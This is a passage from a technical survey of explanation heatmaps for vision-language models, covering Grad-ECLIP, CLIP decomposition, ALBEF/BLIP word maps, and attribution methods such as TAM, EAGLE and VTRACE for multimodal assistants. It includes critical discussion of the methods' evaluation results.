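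$$\frac{\partial \cos(\mathbf{e},\mathbf{t})}{\partial \mathbf{e}} = \frac{1}{\|\mathbf{e}\|}\Big(\frac{\mathbf{t}}{\|\mathbf{t}\|} - \cos(\mathbf{e},\mathbf{t})\,\frac{\mathbf{e}}{\|\mathbf{e}\|}\Big).$$

The text supplies the direction that the trained weights of one class would supply in a classifier, so the user can ask about any sentence without training a new classifier. Because cosine similarity ignores the length of $\mathbf{e}$, the second term ensures that the dot product of the gradient and $\mathbf{e}$ is always zero. The heatmap can therefore rank patches, but its values do not divide a similarity score, such as 0.3, among them.

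On CLIP's convolutional versions, the target layer can be the last convolutional layer, as in the original Grad-CAM method. Baldrati, Bertini and colleagues (2023) did this with written descriptions of artworks in *Exploiting CLIP-based Multi-modal Approach for Artwork Classification and Retrieval*. They show four heatmaps and judge that CLIP focuses on the most significant parts of each picture. These examples illustrate the method but do not test it. *CLIPCAM* (2022) used Grad-CAM on CLIP to locate objects and actions named in a text.

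As usual for ViTs, the patch tokens after the last block of CLIP's ViT versions have zero gradient, so the target layer has to be earlier. CLIP-ES, a segmentation method that Wall and colleagues describe, uses the first layer normalization of the last block. It also takes the gradient after a softmax over a list of class texts, which mixes in evidence about the other texts. This can help with CLIP because the softmax gradient cancels much of what the texts share, but the map then depends on the list, as it does in CLIP Surgery.

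### gScoreCAM

*gScoreCAM* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2022) uses gradients to choose channels but not to weight them. It builds on Score-CAM, which weights each channel by the score of a masked image and so needs one forward pass per channel. gScoreCAM needs fewer passes because it keeps only 300 of the 3,072 channels, those with the highest gradients (Chen's project page, *gScoreCAM, What objects is CLIP looking at?*). It drops the rest because the channels of CLIP's ResNet-50 are much noisier than those of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, according to the official readme reproduced in Replicate's *gscorecam clip analyzer*.

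gScoreCAM uses the gradient only to choose which channels to test, so a misleading gradient can exclude a useful channel but cannot give a tested one too much weight. In zero-shot object detection, gScoreCAM performed about as well as Score-CAM and ran 8 to 10 times faster. Chen and colleagues also report that it did much better than the generic gradient-times-attention rule, RISE and the other CAM methods, especially in scenes with several objects.

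These results measure localization. The paper's 2022 appendix describes getting a bounding box by splitting the heatmap into bright and dark areas with an automatic threshold, drawing a box around each bright area and keeping the largest box. A map that correctly marked only the dog's head would produce a small box and could fail the test.

### Grad-ECLIP step by step

*Grad-ECLIP*, which Zhao, Wang and colleagues published in 2024 and extended in 2025, needs a single backward pass. It starts from the vector $\mathbf{o}$ that the class token receives from the last attention step, and works as follows:

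1. Write the final class token as the sum of its value before the last block and $\mathbf{o}$. Treat the remaining steps to the image embedding as linear, so that the match score splits into one part from $\mathbf{o}$ and another from the earlier blocks.
2. Approximate the part from $\mathbf{o}$ as a weighted sum of its channels. The weights that match the score's slope are the gradients, $w_c = \partial S/\partial o_c$, where $S$ is the match score.
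3. Replace $\mathbf{o}$ with the sum it came from, $\sum_i \lambda_i \mathbf{v}_i$, where $\mathbf{v}_i$ is the value vector of patch $i$ and $\lambda_i$ its attention weight. Each patch then has its own term.
4. Replace the attention weight with a "loosened" one, the query-key score rescaled to run from 0 to 1 over the image, and set negative results to zero.

The heatmap is

$$H_i = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\lambda_i \sum_c w_c\, v_{ic}\Big), \qquad \lambda_i = \frac{s_i-\min s}{\max s-\min s}, \qquad s_i = \mathbf{q}_{\text{CLS}}\cdot\mathbf{k}_i .$$

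Grad-CAM has to average a channel's gradient over all patches, but Grad-ECLIP does not because $\mathbf{o}$ is a single vector. Up to step 3, Grad-ECLIP's value for a patch is the gradient-times-attention product for the last block.

Step 4 is there because CLIP's softmax attention is extremely sparse. With the softmax weights left in, the Grad-ECLIP map looked like the raw attention map. The query-key scores of 6, 3 and 2 in the AGCAM example would get loosened weights of 1, 0.25 and 0. Adding the same constant to every score doesn't change these weights, which is an advantage over AGCAM's sigmoid. But the patch with the lowest score always gets a weight of zero, however well its content matches the text, and one patch with an unusually high score pushes the other weights towards zero.

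CLIP did not use the loosened weights, so the final map no longer estimates each patch's contribution. The derivation also has no separate term for the last block's MLP. When Zhao and colleagues make the heatmap, they run the attention layer with one head, whereas CLIP computes its score with several. They prefer the single-head map because it is cleaner. In their examples for "dog" and "car", the multi-head version also highlighted the surroundings, but CLIP may use the surroundings in its score. Zhao and colleagues criticize CLIP Surgery for changing the model's structure, but their own method also does this, to a lesser degree.

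### How Grad-ECLIP scored

The main test used the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet and CLIP's ViT-B/16. At each step Zhao and colleagues removed or restored 0.5% of the pixels in the heatmap's order, then checked whether CLIP still gave the right class name the highest score. They averaged accuracy over 100 steps. The localization scores come from 12,419 images with object masks, and the Pointing Game counts a hit only when the peak lies on the mask. "Gap" is insertion minus deletion:

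| Method | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | Gap | Pointing Game | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 0.383 | 0.249 | −0.134 | 0.122 | 0.001 |
| Rollout | 0.408 | 0.280 | −0.128 | 0.138 | 0.011 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.342 | 0.268 | −0.074 | 0.185 | 0.125 |
| Generic rule | 0.336 | 0.361 | 0.025 | 0.471 | 0.089 |
| MaskCLIP | 0.285 | 0.334 | 0.049 | 0.404 | 0.248 |
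| CLIP Surgery | 0.312 | 0.383 | 0.070 | 0.576 | 0.347 |
| Grad-ECLIP, all $\lambda_i = 1$ | 0.254 | 0.372 | 0.118 | 0.836 | 0.331 |
| Grad-ECLIP | 0.246 | 0.384 | 0.137 | 0.890 | 0.287 |

Grad-ECLIP's lead comes from the deletion test. On insertion it tied with CLIP Surgery, whose maps give the whole object nearly the same high value. These maps restore the object quickly but don't identify which pixels matter most. Their even coverage also explains CLIP Surgery's higher IoU. Most of Grad-ECLIP's lead remains when every patch gets the same spatial weight, so the value vectors and channel weights account for most of it.

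A random ranking would also have a negative gap in this table, so a negative gap does not mean that a method is worse than chance. This is because the test stops at 50% of the pixels: the deletion images always keep at least half of the picture, and the insertion images never contain more than half. The Pointing Game is easier to interpret. Objects fill about 18% of an image in the sample from this dataset that Nishankar and colleagues measured, so random points would hit the object about that often. Grad-CAM's peaks do about as well as random points, and those of raw attention and rollout do worse. The Grad-CAM baseline used the output of the second-to-last block, and the experiment does not show how it would do at another layer.

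The significance tests' p-values below 0.001 overstate the evidence. The tests pair the accuracies of the two best methods at each step along the curves, and neighbouring steps on a smooth curve are not independent.

With full captions from COCO, the spatial weights mattered more. When Zhao and colleagues scored the altered images on whether a caption still retrieved the right picture, the gap was 0.033 for Grad-ECLIP and 0.001 without the spatial weights. MaskCLIP scored 0.010 and CLIP Surgery −0.037. Adding more blocks to the map made it worse, lowering the gap from 0.033 with the last block alone to 0.027 with two blocks, −0.044 with four and −0.147 with all twelve.

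Because CLIP's text encoder is also a transformer, the same calculation gives each word in the caption a value, using the end token instead of the class token. For the text encoder, combining the last eight blocks worked best.

Zhao and colleagues also asked 34 people to guess which of two captions CLIP would score higher. Accuracy rose from 67.6% without heatmaps to 80.0% with them. The reported p-value of 0.032 corresponds to a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give about 0.066. Participants always did the set without heatmaps first, so practice may account for part of the gain.

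### Attributes and the objects they belong to

The maps also suggest that CLIP treats a phrase more like a sum of its words than a requirement that all of them match. In a photograph of horses that were not white, the map for "white horse" highlighted the horses much as the map for "horse" did, and the map for "white" highlighted nothing. Across 60 COCO images, adding the maps of two single words nearly reproduced the map of the phrase, with a cosine similarity of 0.975 for adjectives that fitted the picture and 0.948 for those that did not. Multiplying the maps, which keeps only the places where both words match, gave 0.787 and 0.581. Similarly, phrases with a wrong word usually had about as high a match score as the noun alone.

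Part of this additivity follows from the method. The text affects a Grad-ECLIP map only through the channel weights, which depend linearly on the normalized text embedding. If the text encoder places "young horse" near the sum of "young" and "horse", the maps will add up too, apart from the effect of the ReLU. The finding is therefore largely about the text encoder. It still points to a real weakness, because a score that only added up matching words could not distinguish a red cube beside a blue sphere from a blue cube beside a red sphere.

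On 50 rendered scenes of simple shapes, Zhao and colleagues compared the map for each attribute with the outlines of the objects that had it:

| Attribute | Average cosine similarity with the correct objects |
|---|---|
| Colour | 0.665 |
| Shape | 0.596 |
| Material | 0.577 |
| Size | 0.465 |
| Location | 0.276 |

Adding "left" to "sphere" did not change the map. The similarity also depends on how much of the picture the correct objects fill, so small differences between attributes mean little. Zhao and colleagues add that no heatmap is perfectly faithful, so a poor map may come from an error in the method rather than in CLIP. Comparing the scores for "left sphere" and "right sphere" on the same picture would test "left" directly.

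### Splitting the image embedding into layers, heads and patches

The sum in step 1 of Grad-ECLIP can be carried through the whole image encoder without a gradient. The final class token equals its starting value plus everything the blocks added to it, and each attention step's addition is itself a sum over heads and patches. If the scaling in the final normalization is held at its actual value, the projection to the image embedding is linear, apart from a constant. The match score then splits into

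$$S = S_0 + \sum_{\ell} S^{\text{MLP}}_\ell + \sum_{\ell}\sum_{h}\sum_{i} \frac{\mathbf{c}^{(\ell,h)}_i\cdot\mathbf{t}}{\|\mathbf{e}\|\,\|\mathbf{t}\|} ,$$

where $\mathbf{c}^{(\ell,h)}_i$ is what the class token took from token $i$ through head $h$ of block $\ell$, after projection. $S_0$ collects the starting value and the constant. Adding up the last term over heads and blocks gives each patch a signed share. If a photograph scores 0.25 for "dog", the dog's patches might supply 0.12, the background −0.03 and the parts that belong to no patch 0.16. The last figure matters, because a heatmap cannot show it.

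Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt introduced this kind of analysis for CLIP in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition* (2023). They found that the last four attention layers supply most of the direct contributions, and that replacing the MLPs' direct contributions with their averages over many images reduces accuracy only slightly. Some heads specialized in a property such as shape or location, and they used this to remove heads that responded to misleading cues. Using the patch shares to segment objects also worked well.

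The split is arithmetically exact but covers only direct contributions. An early block may add almost nothing to the class token and still determine the patch-token information that later blocks use.

### Pairs of words and regions

The maps above assign one value to each patch for the whole text. For "a dog beside a red car", they can't show whether a bright patch matched "dog" or "car". A user can make a separate map for each word by embedding the word alone, but CLIP then processes each word without the rest of the sentence.

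The cosine can be attributed to patches and words without splitting up the caption, because it is a dot product of two normalized embeddings. If the image embedding is a sum of patch terms $\mathbf{c}_i$ and the text embedding a sum of word terms $\mathbf{d}_j$, their dot product is $\sum_i\sum_j \mathbf{c}_i\cdot\mathbf{d}_j$, which gives a table with one value for each pair of patch and word. In *Explaining Caption-Image Interactions in CLIP Models with Second-Order Attributions*, Möller, Tilli and colleagues derived such tables for any pair of differentiable encoders. Instead of direct contributions, they use the gradients of each embedding with respect to its inputs, averaged along a path from a neutral input to the real one. They report that CLIP matches parts of captions with the right regions, but that its ability to do so varies greatly between object classes and is worse on unfamiliar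 kinds of images.

Another method removes patches and words and measures their interaction. Suppose the similarity is 0.28 with the dog's patch and the word "dog" both present, 0.20 with only the patch, 0.19 with only the word and 0.18 with neither. The interaction is 0.28 − 0.20 − 0.19 + 0.18 = 0.07, which is the gain that occurs only when both are present. Baniecki, Muschalik and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Similarity in Vision-Language Encoders with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions*, estimated such interactions over many random subsets of the other patches and words. They found that pairwise explanations outperformed single-input heatmaps on COCO and ImageNet. The method requires many more model runs, and the masked inputs raise the same doubts as in other removal tests.

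### Word-by-word maps in ALBEF and BLIP

ALBEF and BLIP contain text layers with cross-attention, in which each word's query draws on the keys and values of the image tokens. For image-text matching, a classifier then reads the text side's class token and outputs a score for "match". The cross-attention matrix $A^{(h)}$ of head $h$ has one row per text token and one column per image token. With $y$ for the match score and $N$ for the number of patches, Wall and colleagues give Grad-CAM for word $j$ as

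$$\alpha_{h,j} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{\partial y}{\partial A^{(h)}_{ji}}, \qquad L_{ji} = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_h \alpha_{h,j}\,A^{(h)}_{ji}\Big).$$

The heads play the part of channels, and each word gets its own map over the patches.

Several published versions skip the averaging and multiply each attention weight by its own gradient. Take a word with two heads and two patches:

| | Attention to P1, P2 | Gradient at P1, P2 | Average gradient |
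|---|---|---|---|
| Head 1 | 0.6, 0.1 | 0.4, 0 | 0.2 |
| Head 2 | 0.1, 0.7 | −0.3, 0.1 | −0.1 |

The averaged formula gives 0.11 for P1 and −0.05 for P2, and the negative value is set to zero. Multiplying entry by entry, removing negative products and averaging the heads gives 0.12 for P1 and 0.035 for P2, so P2 appears only in this second map.

Only two tensors in a cross-attention layer can be drawn on the image. One is the attention matrix, which has one column per image token. The other is the set of normalized image tokens from which the layer computes its keys and values, with one row per patch. After the attention step, every tensor has one row per word, and each row mixes information from the whole image, so it can't be laid out as a grid of patches. Grad-CAM on the image tokens gives one map for the whole caption, because the gradient reaches those tokens through all the words together.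 The attention matrix has a separate row for each word, so it can show which patches each word attends to.

The formula can fail in the last layers because the match score depends only on the text's class token. After the last exchange between text tokens, the attention rows of the other words therefore have zero gradient. Wall and colleagues show this on BLIP with the caption "A dog on a white bed". The middle layers gave the most localized maps, while the later ones became diffuse or vanished for ordinary words. A workaround avoids blank maps by taking the head weights from the class token's row and applying them to the word's attention, but those weights describe each head's importance to the class token, not to the word.

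ALBEF's own cross-attention maps come from the third layer of its multimodal encoder and are averaged over heads and words. ALBEF also applied Grad-CAM to the image encoder's last self-attention layer, using the similarity of the separate image and text embeddings as the target. According to Wall and colleagues, the cross-attention maps localized more finely. Averaging over words gives the bus in "the man left of the bus" as much weight as the man, although the phrase refers only to him. The segmentation method IteRPrimE tries to correct this.

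### What a grounding claim can rest on

If the word-level map for "dog" falls on the dog, it shows that the word attended to tokens at the dog's position in that layer, and that more of that attention in the heads concerned would slightly raise the match score. Papers often go further and present these maps as evidence of grounding, meaning that the model connects a word with the right part of the picture. So that readers can check even the narrower claim, Wall and colleagues ask authors to name the score, the word and how they combined words, heads and layers.

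The map doesn't show that the model understood the phrase. The "white horse" map was in the right place even though the description was false. It also doesn't show that the score depended on the highlighted region, because that requires a removal test. Supporting a claim that the model grounds attributes or relations requires caption pairs that differ in only one respect, such as "a dog on a white bed" and "a dog on a black bed" for the same photograph. If the model gives both captions about the same score, a sharp heatmap on the bed is not evidence that it matched the colour.

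## Attributing the answers of multimodal assistants to image regions

ALBEF and BLIP score a caption that already exists. A multimodal assistant such as LLaVA-1.5 writes its own text one token at a time, so a heatmap for its answer has to explain a series of choices. An image encoder, usually a ViT, turns the picture into patch tokens. A small trained network, the projector, converts these into image tokens that a language model can process together with the words. The language model then chooses token $y_t$ from

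$$p(y_t \mid \text{image},\ \text{prompt},\ y_1,\dots,y_{t-1}) .$$

The earlier words in an answer often determine the next one. After "A cat is perched on a banana", the word "tree" is likely with or without the picture. An explanation therefore has to separate what an image region adds from what the text alone predicts.

### Why the raw maps for one word mislead

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Token Activation Map to Visually Explain Multimodal LLMs*, give the example of the word "fork" in a caption by Qwen2-VL-2B, an open assistant with about two billion parameters. The simplest map for "fork" scores the final vector $\mathbf{f}_i$ of each image token with the weights that the model's output layer uses for that word, and sets negative results to zero:

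$$A_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(\mathbf{f}_i\cdot\mathbf{w}_{\text{fork}}) .$$

The resulting map for "fork" also highlighted areas that lit up for "plate", which came earlier in the caption. Li and colleagues describe this as interference from the earlier word, but the image comes before the answer and the language model's attention runs only from later tokens to earlier ones, so generated words can't change the image tokens. The raw map for "fork" would be the same if "plate" had never appeared. The overlap must come from similar output weights for related words, or from image tokens that hold features of both objects.

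The raw map also has the same flaw as CLIP's similarity maps, because the final vectors of the image tokens cannot affect the word's score. Li and colleagues treat the map as equivalent to Grad-CAM because the gradient at the position that produces the word is proportional to the output weights. Applying those weights to the image tokens is the same substitution as applying a ViT's class-token weights to its patch tokens.

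Attention weights take part in the computation, but averaging them over heads and layers gives a poor map. Kang, Kim and colleagues (2025) found in *Your Large Vision-Language Model Only Needs A Few Attention Heads* that the average maps of LLaVA-1.5-7B were sparse and noisy.

### Attention heads that locate objects

Kang and colleagues then looked for single heads with better maps. They used 1,000 pairs of images and phrases from RefCOCO:

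1. For each phrase, take the attention that its last token pays to the image tokens in every head.
2. Keep the heads that put enough of their attention on the image, which for LLaVA-1.5-7B means at least 24%.
3. Among these, pick the ten heads with the most compact maps for that phrase.
4. Rank the heads by how often they were picked.

To measure compactness, they mark the cells brighter than the map's mean, group the marked cells that touch, and compute the entropy $-\sum_i P_i\log P_i$, where $P_i$ is group $i$'s share of the marked cells. A map with one group has an entropy of 0, and a map with four equal groups has an entropy of 1.39.

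A single bright cell on an empty wall would also give 0, so compactness alone doesn't show that a head finds objects. Kang and colleagues therefore compared the ranking of heads with object masks. The attention of higher-ranked heads overlapped the objects better, with a rank correlation above 0.7 in every model they tested.

Summing the smoothed attention maps of the top three heads was enough to draw a box around the object. On RefCOCO's validation phrases, LLaVA-1.5-7B scored 86.5 without training for the task. Shikra-7B, an assistant trained to output boxes, scored 87.0, and the best earlier method without such training scored 65.0. The ten assistants tested scored between 73.2 and 87.2.

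These heads locate an object named in the prompt before the model generates any text. The scores do not show that the answer depends on those heads. Testing that would require switching them off and measuring the change in the answer. A map from a few layers can also miss part of the exchange between image and text. Zhang (2025), in *Cross modal Information Flow in Multimodal Large Language Models*, found that LLaVA models combine image and text information in two stages, with more general information moving first, in the lower layers.

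### Subtracting the maps of earlier words

Li and colleagues' method, Token Activation Map (TAM), starts from the raw activation map and works as follows:

1. Compute the raw map for the word and for every earlier token in the prompt and the answer.
2. Average the earlier maps, giving more weight to tokens whose own final vectors score highly for the current word. Leave out earlier occurrences of the same word.
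3. Scale this average to match the word's map as closely as possible (by least squares), and subtract it.
4. Remove isolated bright cells with a filter that sorts the values in each 3 by 3 window and gives most weight to the middle ones. Set negative results to zero.

Suppose the raw map for "fork" has values of 3 on the fork, 4 on the plate and 1 on the table, and the averaged earlier maps have 1, 4 and 1. The best scale factor is 20/18, or 1.11. Subtracting the scaled average leaves 1.89, −0.44 and −0.11, so only the fork stays bright.

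Liang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence Recomposition and Predictive Context Residualization for Visual Attribution*, refine TAM with ERCR. This method processes the image at 50%, 75% and 100% of its size, which changes the part of the picture each token covers, and averages the three maps for each word. Like TAM, it subtracts the earlier words' maps, but with different weights.

Both teams tested Qwen2-VL-2B on captions for 5,000 COCO images. For nouns, they measured the IoU with the object's mask. For function words such as "and" or "the", they measured the share of the image that stays below the brightness threshold of the nouns, on the assumption that these words need no visual evidence. The combined score is the harmonic mean of the two. All scores are percentages:

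| Method | Object words | Function words | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollout | 5.7 | 96.5 | 10.8 |
| Raw attention | 8.2 | 92.9 | 15.1 |
| AttnLRP | 9.9 | 52.4 | 16.7 |
| Raw activation map | 21.2 | 51.9 | 30.1 |
| TAM | 27.4 | 68.4 | 39.1 |
| ERCR | 29.4 | 91.6 | 44.5 |

TAM improved the combined score over the raw map in all seven assistants that Li and colleagues tested, by 5.5 to 11.0 points on COCO. On Qwen2-VL-2B, most of ERCR's lead over TAM comes from function words. The function-word score assumes that these words should not highlight anything in the image, which is doubtful because Li and colleagues count pronouns as function words. The choice between "his" and "her" can depend on the person in the picture, yet a map that highlights that person scores lower.

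When subtracting the maps of earlier words, TAM gives more weight to words closely related to the current one, while ERCR gives more weight to unrelated words, whose maps are less likely to contain evidence for the current word. In an ablation with a single image size, Liang and colleagues compared both weightings with a plain average. The IoU for object words was 27.4 with TAM's weights, 27.1 with ERCR's and 27.8 with the plain average. The function-word scores were 68.4, 91.4 and 49.9, respectively. The choice of weights therefore barely affected how well the map covered an object, and mainly determined how dark the maps for function words became.

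Subtraction also removes real evidence when two words share a region, as "man" and "shirt" do, a risk that Liang and colleagues acknowledge. For object words, their subtraction removed 83% of the map's total outside the object, but also 58% of the total inside it.

Li and colleagues rejected perturbation tests because an assistant writes a different sentence when part of the image is missing. Liang and colleagues avoided the problem by keeping the original caption fixed and recomputing the probability of the same word after the same earlier words. The table shows the fraction of its original probability that an object word typically kept (the geometric mean) after they removed the highest-ranked 10% of the image:

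| Method | Qwen2-VL-2B | InternVL2.5-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Raw activation map | 42% | 88% |
| TAM | 39% | 34% |
| ERCR | 30% | 29% |

TAM and ERCR thus find regions that matter, although they use vectors that don't affect the word's score. The image tokens' final vectors probably resemble the earlier versions that the model did use. The comparison includes no random ranking, so it doesn't show how much of the loss a random 10% would cause. Both methods need little compute. On Qwen2-VL-2B, TAM took 1.6 seconds per sample and ERCR 1.9, and each used about 7 GB of memory.

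### Searching for the regions an answer needs

*Where do Large Vision-Language Models Look at when Answering Questions?* (Xing, Kuo and colleagues, 2025) adapts iGOS++, an older method that uses gradients to optimize a mask over the image. Many words in a free-form answer have little to do with the picture, so the adapted method first selects the visually relevant tokens and explains only those.

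A common way to select tokens that depend on the image is to compare each token's probability with and without the image. Chen, Guo and colleagues (2025) object in *Where MLLMs Attend and What They Rely On* that the probability can rise and then fall as image regions are added. If a token has a probability of 0.6 without the image, 0.9 with half of it and 0.6 with all of it, the difference is zero even though the image affects the prediction.

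Their own method, EAGLE, only runs the model and needs no gradients or internal activations. The user chooses the words to explain, and the prompt and the earlier words stay fixed. EAGLE divides the image into 64 superpixels, which are groups of neighbouring pixels with similar colours. For a set of regions $S$ from the full set $V$, it computes

$$F(S)=\sum_{t}\Big[p(y_t\mid S)+1-p(y_t\mid V\setminus S)\Big],$$

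where the sum runs over the chosen words. The first term is high when the regions in $S$ are enough to produce the word, and the rest is high when the word becomes unlikely without them. If a word has a probability of 0.7 with only $S$ visible and 0.2 with only $S$ hidden, $F(S)$ is 1.5.

A greedy search ranks the regions by how much they raise $F$, and regions that raise it a lot appear bright on the map. Each of the 2,080 candidate sets $S$ requires two images, one with $S$ and one without it.

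Chen and colleagues compared word-level maps on COCO captions. LLaVA-CAM is an earlier adaptation of a Grad-CAM variant. The table gives results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, with an extra column for LLaVA-1.5-7B:

| Method | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) | Peak on the object | Peak on the object, LLaVA-1.5 | Memory | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-CAM | 0.417 | 0.477 | 0.14 | 0.12 | 44 GB | 25 s |
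| iGOS++ (adapted) | 0.482 | 0.348 | 0.60 | 0.56 | 82 GB | 53 s |
| TAM | 0.577 | 0.317 | 0.41 | 0.14 | 19 GB | 5 s |
| EAGLE | 0.811 | 0.213 | 0.74 | 0.78 | 18 GB | 436 s |

As with other greedy searches, EAGLE leads on insertion and deletion largely because it optimizes for something close to what those metrics measure. The Pointing Game scores in the two "peak" columns are more independent evidence, and EAGLE scores highest there too. All the scores for LLaVA-1.5 match fractions of 77 to within rounding, which suggests a test on about 77 objects. A sample of that size can support a gap of 0.78 to 0.56 but not much smaller ones.

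TAM scored low on LLaVA-1.5, but in the TAM team's tests it raised the same model's combined IoU score by 8 points. Chen and colleagues attribute the low score to TAM's reliance on activations, which they find useful only in stronger assistants. The two tests also measure different things, since one stray bright cell can move the heatmap's peak to the wrong place while barely changing the IoU.

The search takes over seven minutes per explanation. That may be acceptable for investigating a single failure, but TAM is about 90 times faster and so more practical for thousands of captions.

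### Tracing evidence through generated reasoning

Many newer assistants write out their reasoning before they answer. An image region can therefore shape the answer indirectly, by influencing a word in the reasoning that later words draw on. In *Tracing the Evidence*, Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026) give an example in which the key evidence was an officer's cap. The cap ranked 164th among 176 image patches by its direct contribution to the answer. Following the strongest route through the reasoning raised it to 51st, and adding up all the routes raised it to 2nd.

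They also found that existing methods rank image tokens below text tokens. In one case Qwen3-VL correctly counted two dogs, but two earlier methods placed no image patch among the ten most important tokens. Many of the top-ranked tokens were option letters, punctuation and words from the question. Their own three-step method, VTRACE, put seven image patches in the top ten.

VTRACE first computes a table $W$ of direct contributions. The entry $W_{ij}$ measures how much the vector that token $j$ receives from an earlier token $i$ through attention points in the same direction as $j$'s total attention input, averaged over the layers. Before this comparison, VTRACE subtracts the average value vector of all image tokens from each image token's value vector, and does the same for the prompt's text tokens, to leave only what is specific to each token. It sets negative contributions to zero.

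The second step adds up all the routes. With $\hat{W}$ for the table divided by its largest entry, the total contribution from each token to each later one is

$$R=\hat{W}+\hat{W}^2+\hat{W}^3+\dots=(I-\hat{W})^{-1}-I .$$

If a cap contributes 0.05 to the answer directly, 0.5 to "wearing" and 0.4 to "badge", and these words contribute 0.6 and 0.5 to the answer, the cap's total contribution is 0.05 + (0.5 × 0.6) + (0.4 × 0.5) = 0.55. The series is finite because tokens can only draw on earlier ones. VTRACE then scores each token by multiplying the contributions it passes on to the answer by one plus the contributions it receives.

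The third step corrects the balance between image and text scores. VTRACE masks the image, then the text of the prompt, then both, and records how far the answer's log-probability falls each time. It then splits the joint effect between image and text with Shapley values. If the drops are 2, 3 and 6, the image gets (2 + 6 − 3)/2 = 2.5 and the text gets (3 + 6 − 2)/2 = 3.5. If the image tokens' scores add up to 10 and the text tokens' to 70, VTRACE multiplies every image score by 5, so that the totals are in the ratio 2.5 to 3.5. The ranking of tokens within each group stays the same.

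Yuan and colleagues tested VTRACE on two sizes of Qwen3-VL and on InternVL3.5-8B, comparing it with seven other methods, including rollout and AttnLRP, on six collections of visual reasoning questions. They held the response fixed and removed or restored input tokens in 20 steps, blurring image regions and replacing words with padding. When they ranked image and text tokens together, VTRACE improved on the best competing method by 7.1% in average insertion and 18.0% in average deletion. For image tokens alone, the gains were 6.8% and 9.3%.

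An ablation on Qwen3-VL-8B shows which steps matter:

| Version | Insertion, image and text | Deletion, image and text | Insertion, image only | Deletion, image only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full VTRACE | 0.610 | 0.187 | 0.631 | 0.327 |
| No subtraction of averages | 0.599 | 0.200 | 0.625 | 0.340 |
| No rebalancing of image and text | 0.602 | 0.200 | 0.631 | 0.327 |
| Direct contributions only | 0.470 | 0.273 | 0.578 | 0.362 |

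Most of the improvement comes from following indirect routes. Rebalancing makes image patches far more visible in a joint ranking but changes measured faithfulness only slightly. It does not change the order of the patches, so a user who wants only a heatmap over the image can skip it.

The sum over routes is still a heuristic. Because $W$ averages over layers, the sum includes routes that the model cannot use directly. For example, a later token that reads from an earlier one in layer 5 cannot get information that the earlier token gathers in layer 30. The tests support the resulting rankings but not the interpretation of a single route as a step in the model's reasoning.

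VTRACE is fast because it builds the table only once, taking a median of 0.26 seconds to explain every token of a response. At about 3,000 tokens, it used 31 GB of memory, while AttnLRP used 87 GB.

### Whether an answer used the image

Removing the image and recomputing the probability of the same answer, as VTRACE does in its third step, is a more direct test of whether the answer used the image than a heatmap. A heatmap can't show this, because rescaling gives even a meaningless map a brightest point. The log-probability of an answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so the drop after removing the image includes the effect on early words that depended on it, even if the later words followed from the text.

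A score for a single word is harder to interpret. EAGLE adds regions in the order it found them, records the word's probability $p_r$ after each, and sums how far these values exceed the lowest one:

$$I_t=\sum_r\big(p_r-\min_j p_j\big).$$

A word that is equally likely throughout scores zero, which Chen and colleagues interpret as reliance on language habits. However, the earlier words stay fixed, so the score measures whether predicting a word requires the image in addition to the words before it. In the caption about the cat, "tree" may score near zero because "banana" already predicts it, although the model may have written "banana" only because of the picture.

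The algorithm in the paper's supplement also differs from the formula, because it sums the gaps below the highest probability. For probabilities of 0.1, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.9, the formula gives 2.4 and the algorithm gives 0.8. Anyone who reuses the score should check which version the code implements.

Multimodal assistants can predict a large part of many answers from text alone. On MMVP, a set of questions about visual details, Qwen2.5-VL-7B's answer tokens averaged a probability of 0.70 over the deletion test, even when EAGLE chose the regions to remove. The tokens whose value changed by more than 0.2 when the whole image was masked averaged 0.37. A map for the full sentence therefore mixes a few words that depend on the image with many that hardly do.

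### Wrong answers and invented objects

When an assistant answers wrongly, a map may suggest whether it missed the right region or misread it. Li and colleagues show a question about a desert that Qwen2-VL could not answer. TAM's map highlighted the desert, and the model had also picked up the key word "year" in the question, so they conclude that the model lacked the knowledge to connect the two. This is a plausible reading of one example, but TAM's map is computed from vectors that the answer does not use, so it shows only that the image tokens there encoded the desert.

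VTRACE's maps were about as faithful for wrong answers as for right ones. With only image tokens ranked, insertion scores were 0.644 for correct answers and 0.636 for incorrect ones, and deletion scores were 0.333 and 0.398. A map of a wrong answer can therefore help show what evidence the model relied on, but not why the model misread it.

Chen and colleagues studied hallucinated objects with RePOPE, a set of yes-or-no questions about whether an object is in a picture. For each wrong answer, they searched for the regions whose removal made the correct answer more likely. When limited to removing 10% of the regions, EAGLE fixed about twice as many errors as the best rival method in each of the three assistants they tested. In one example, LLaVA-1.5 mistook a surfboard for a snowboard, and in another, InternVL3.5 missed a spoon that a fork partly covered. In both cases, the assistant misread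 the relevant part of the picture rather than attending to an unrelated one.

A corrected answer does not prove that the removed region caused the error, because removal also changes the picture in other ways. In one example, Qwen2.5-VL first said that a photograph contained no truck. With the region masked, it reported a truck partly hidden by "a large black shape" that seemed to be edited into the photo, so it had treated the mask as an object in the scene.

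The experiment also does not test whether maps can detect invented objects. EAGLE's search required knowing in advance that the answer was wrong, and it targeted the correct answer. A detector would have to score real and invented objects differently without prior information about which are which. Strong dependence on the image is not enough to separate them, because the invented snowboard was based on a surfboard that was in the image.

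## Vision transformers designed to be explainable

The heatmap methods described so far start from a finished network, and the user has to test whether the map reflects what the network did. Some researchers instead change the network so that calculating the class score also produces the explanation. No separate method then has to be trusted, although the explanation can still mislead its reader. Three kinds of design do this for ViTs:

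| Design | How the class score arises | What the user sees |
|---|---|---|
| B-cos transformer | The network multiplies the image by a matrix that it assembles for that image | A signed contribution for every pixel |
| Prototype model | The network adds up similarities between image regions and learned parts | The matching regions beside regions of training images |
| Class-query or concept model | One vector per class or concept gathers information from the patches | The attention between that vector and the patches |

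### B-cos transformers

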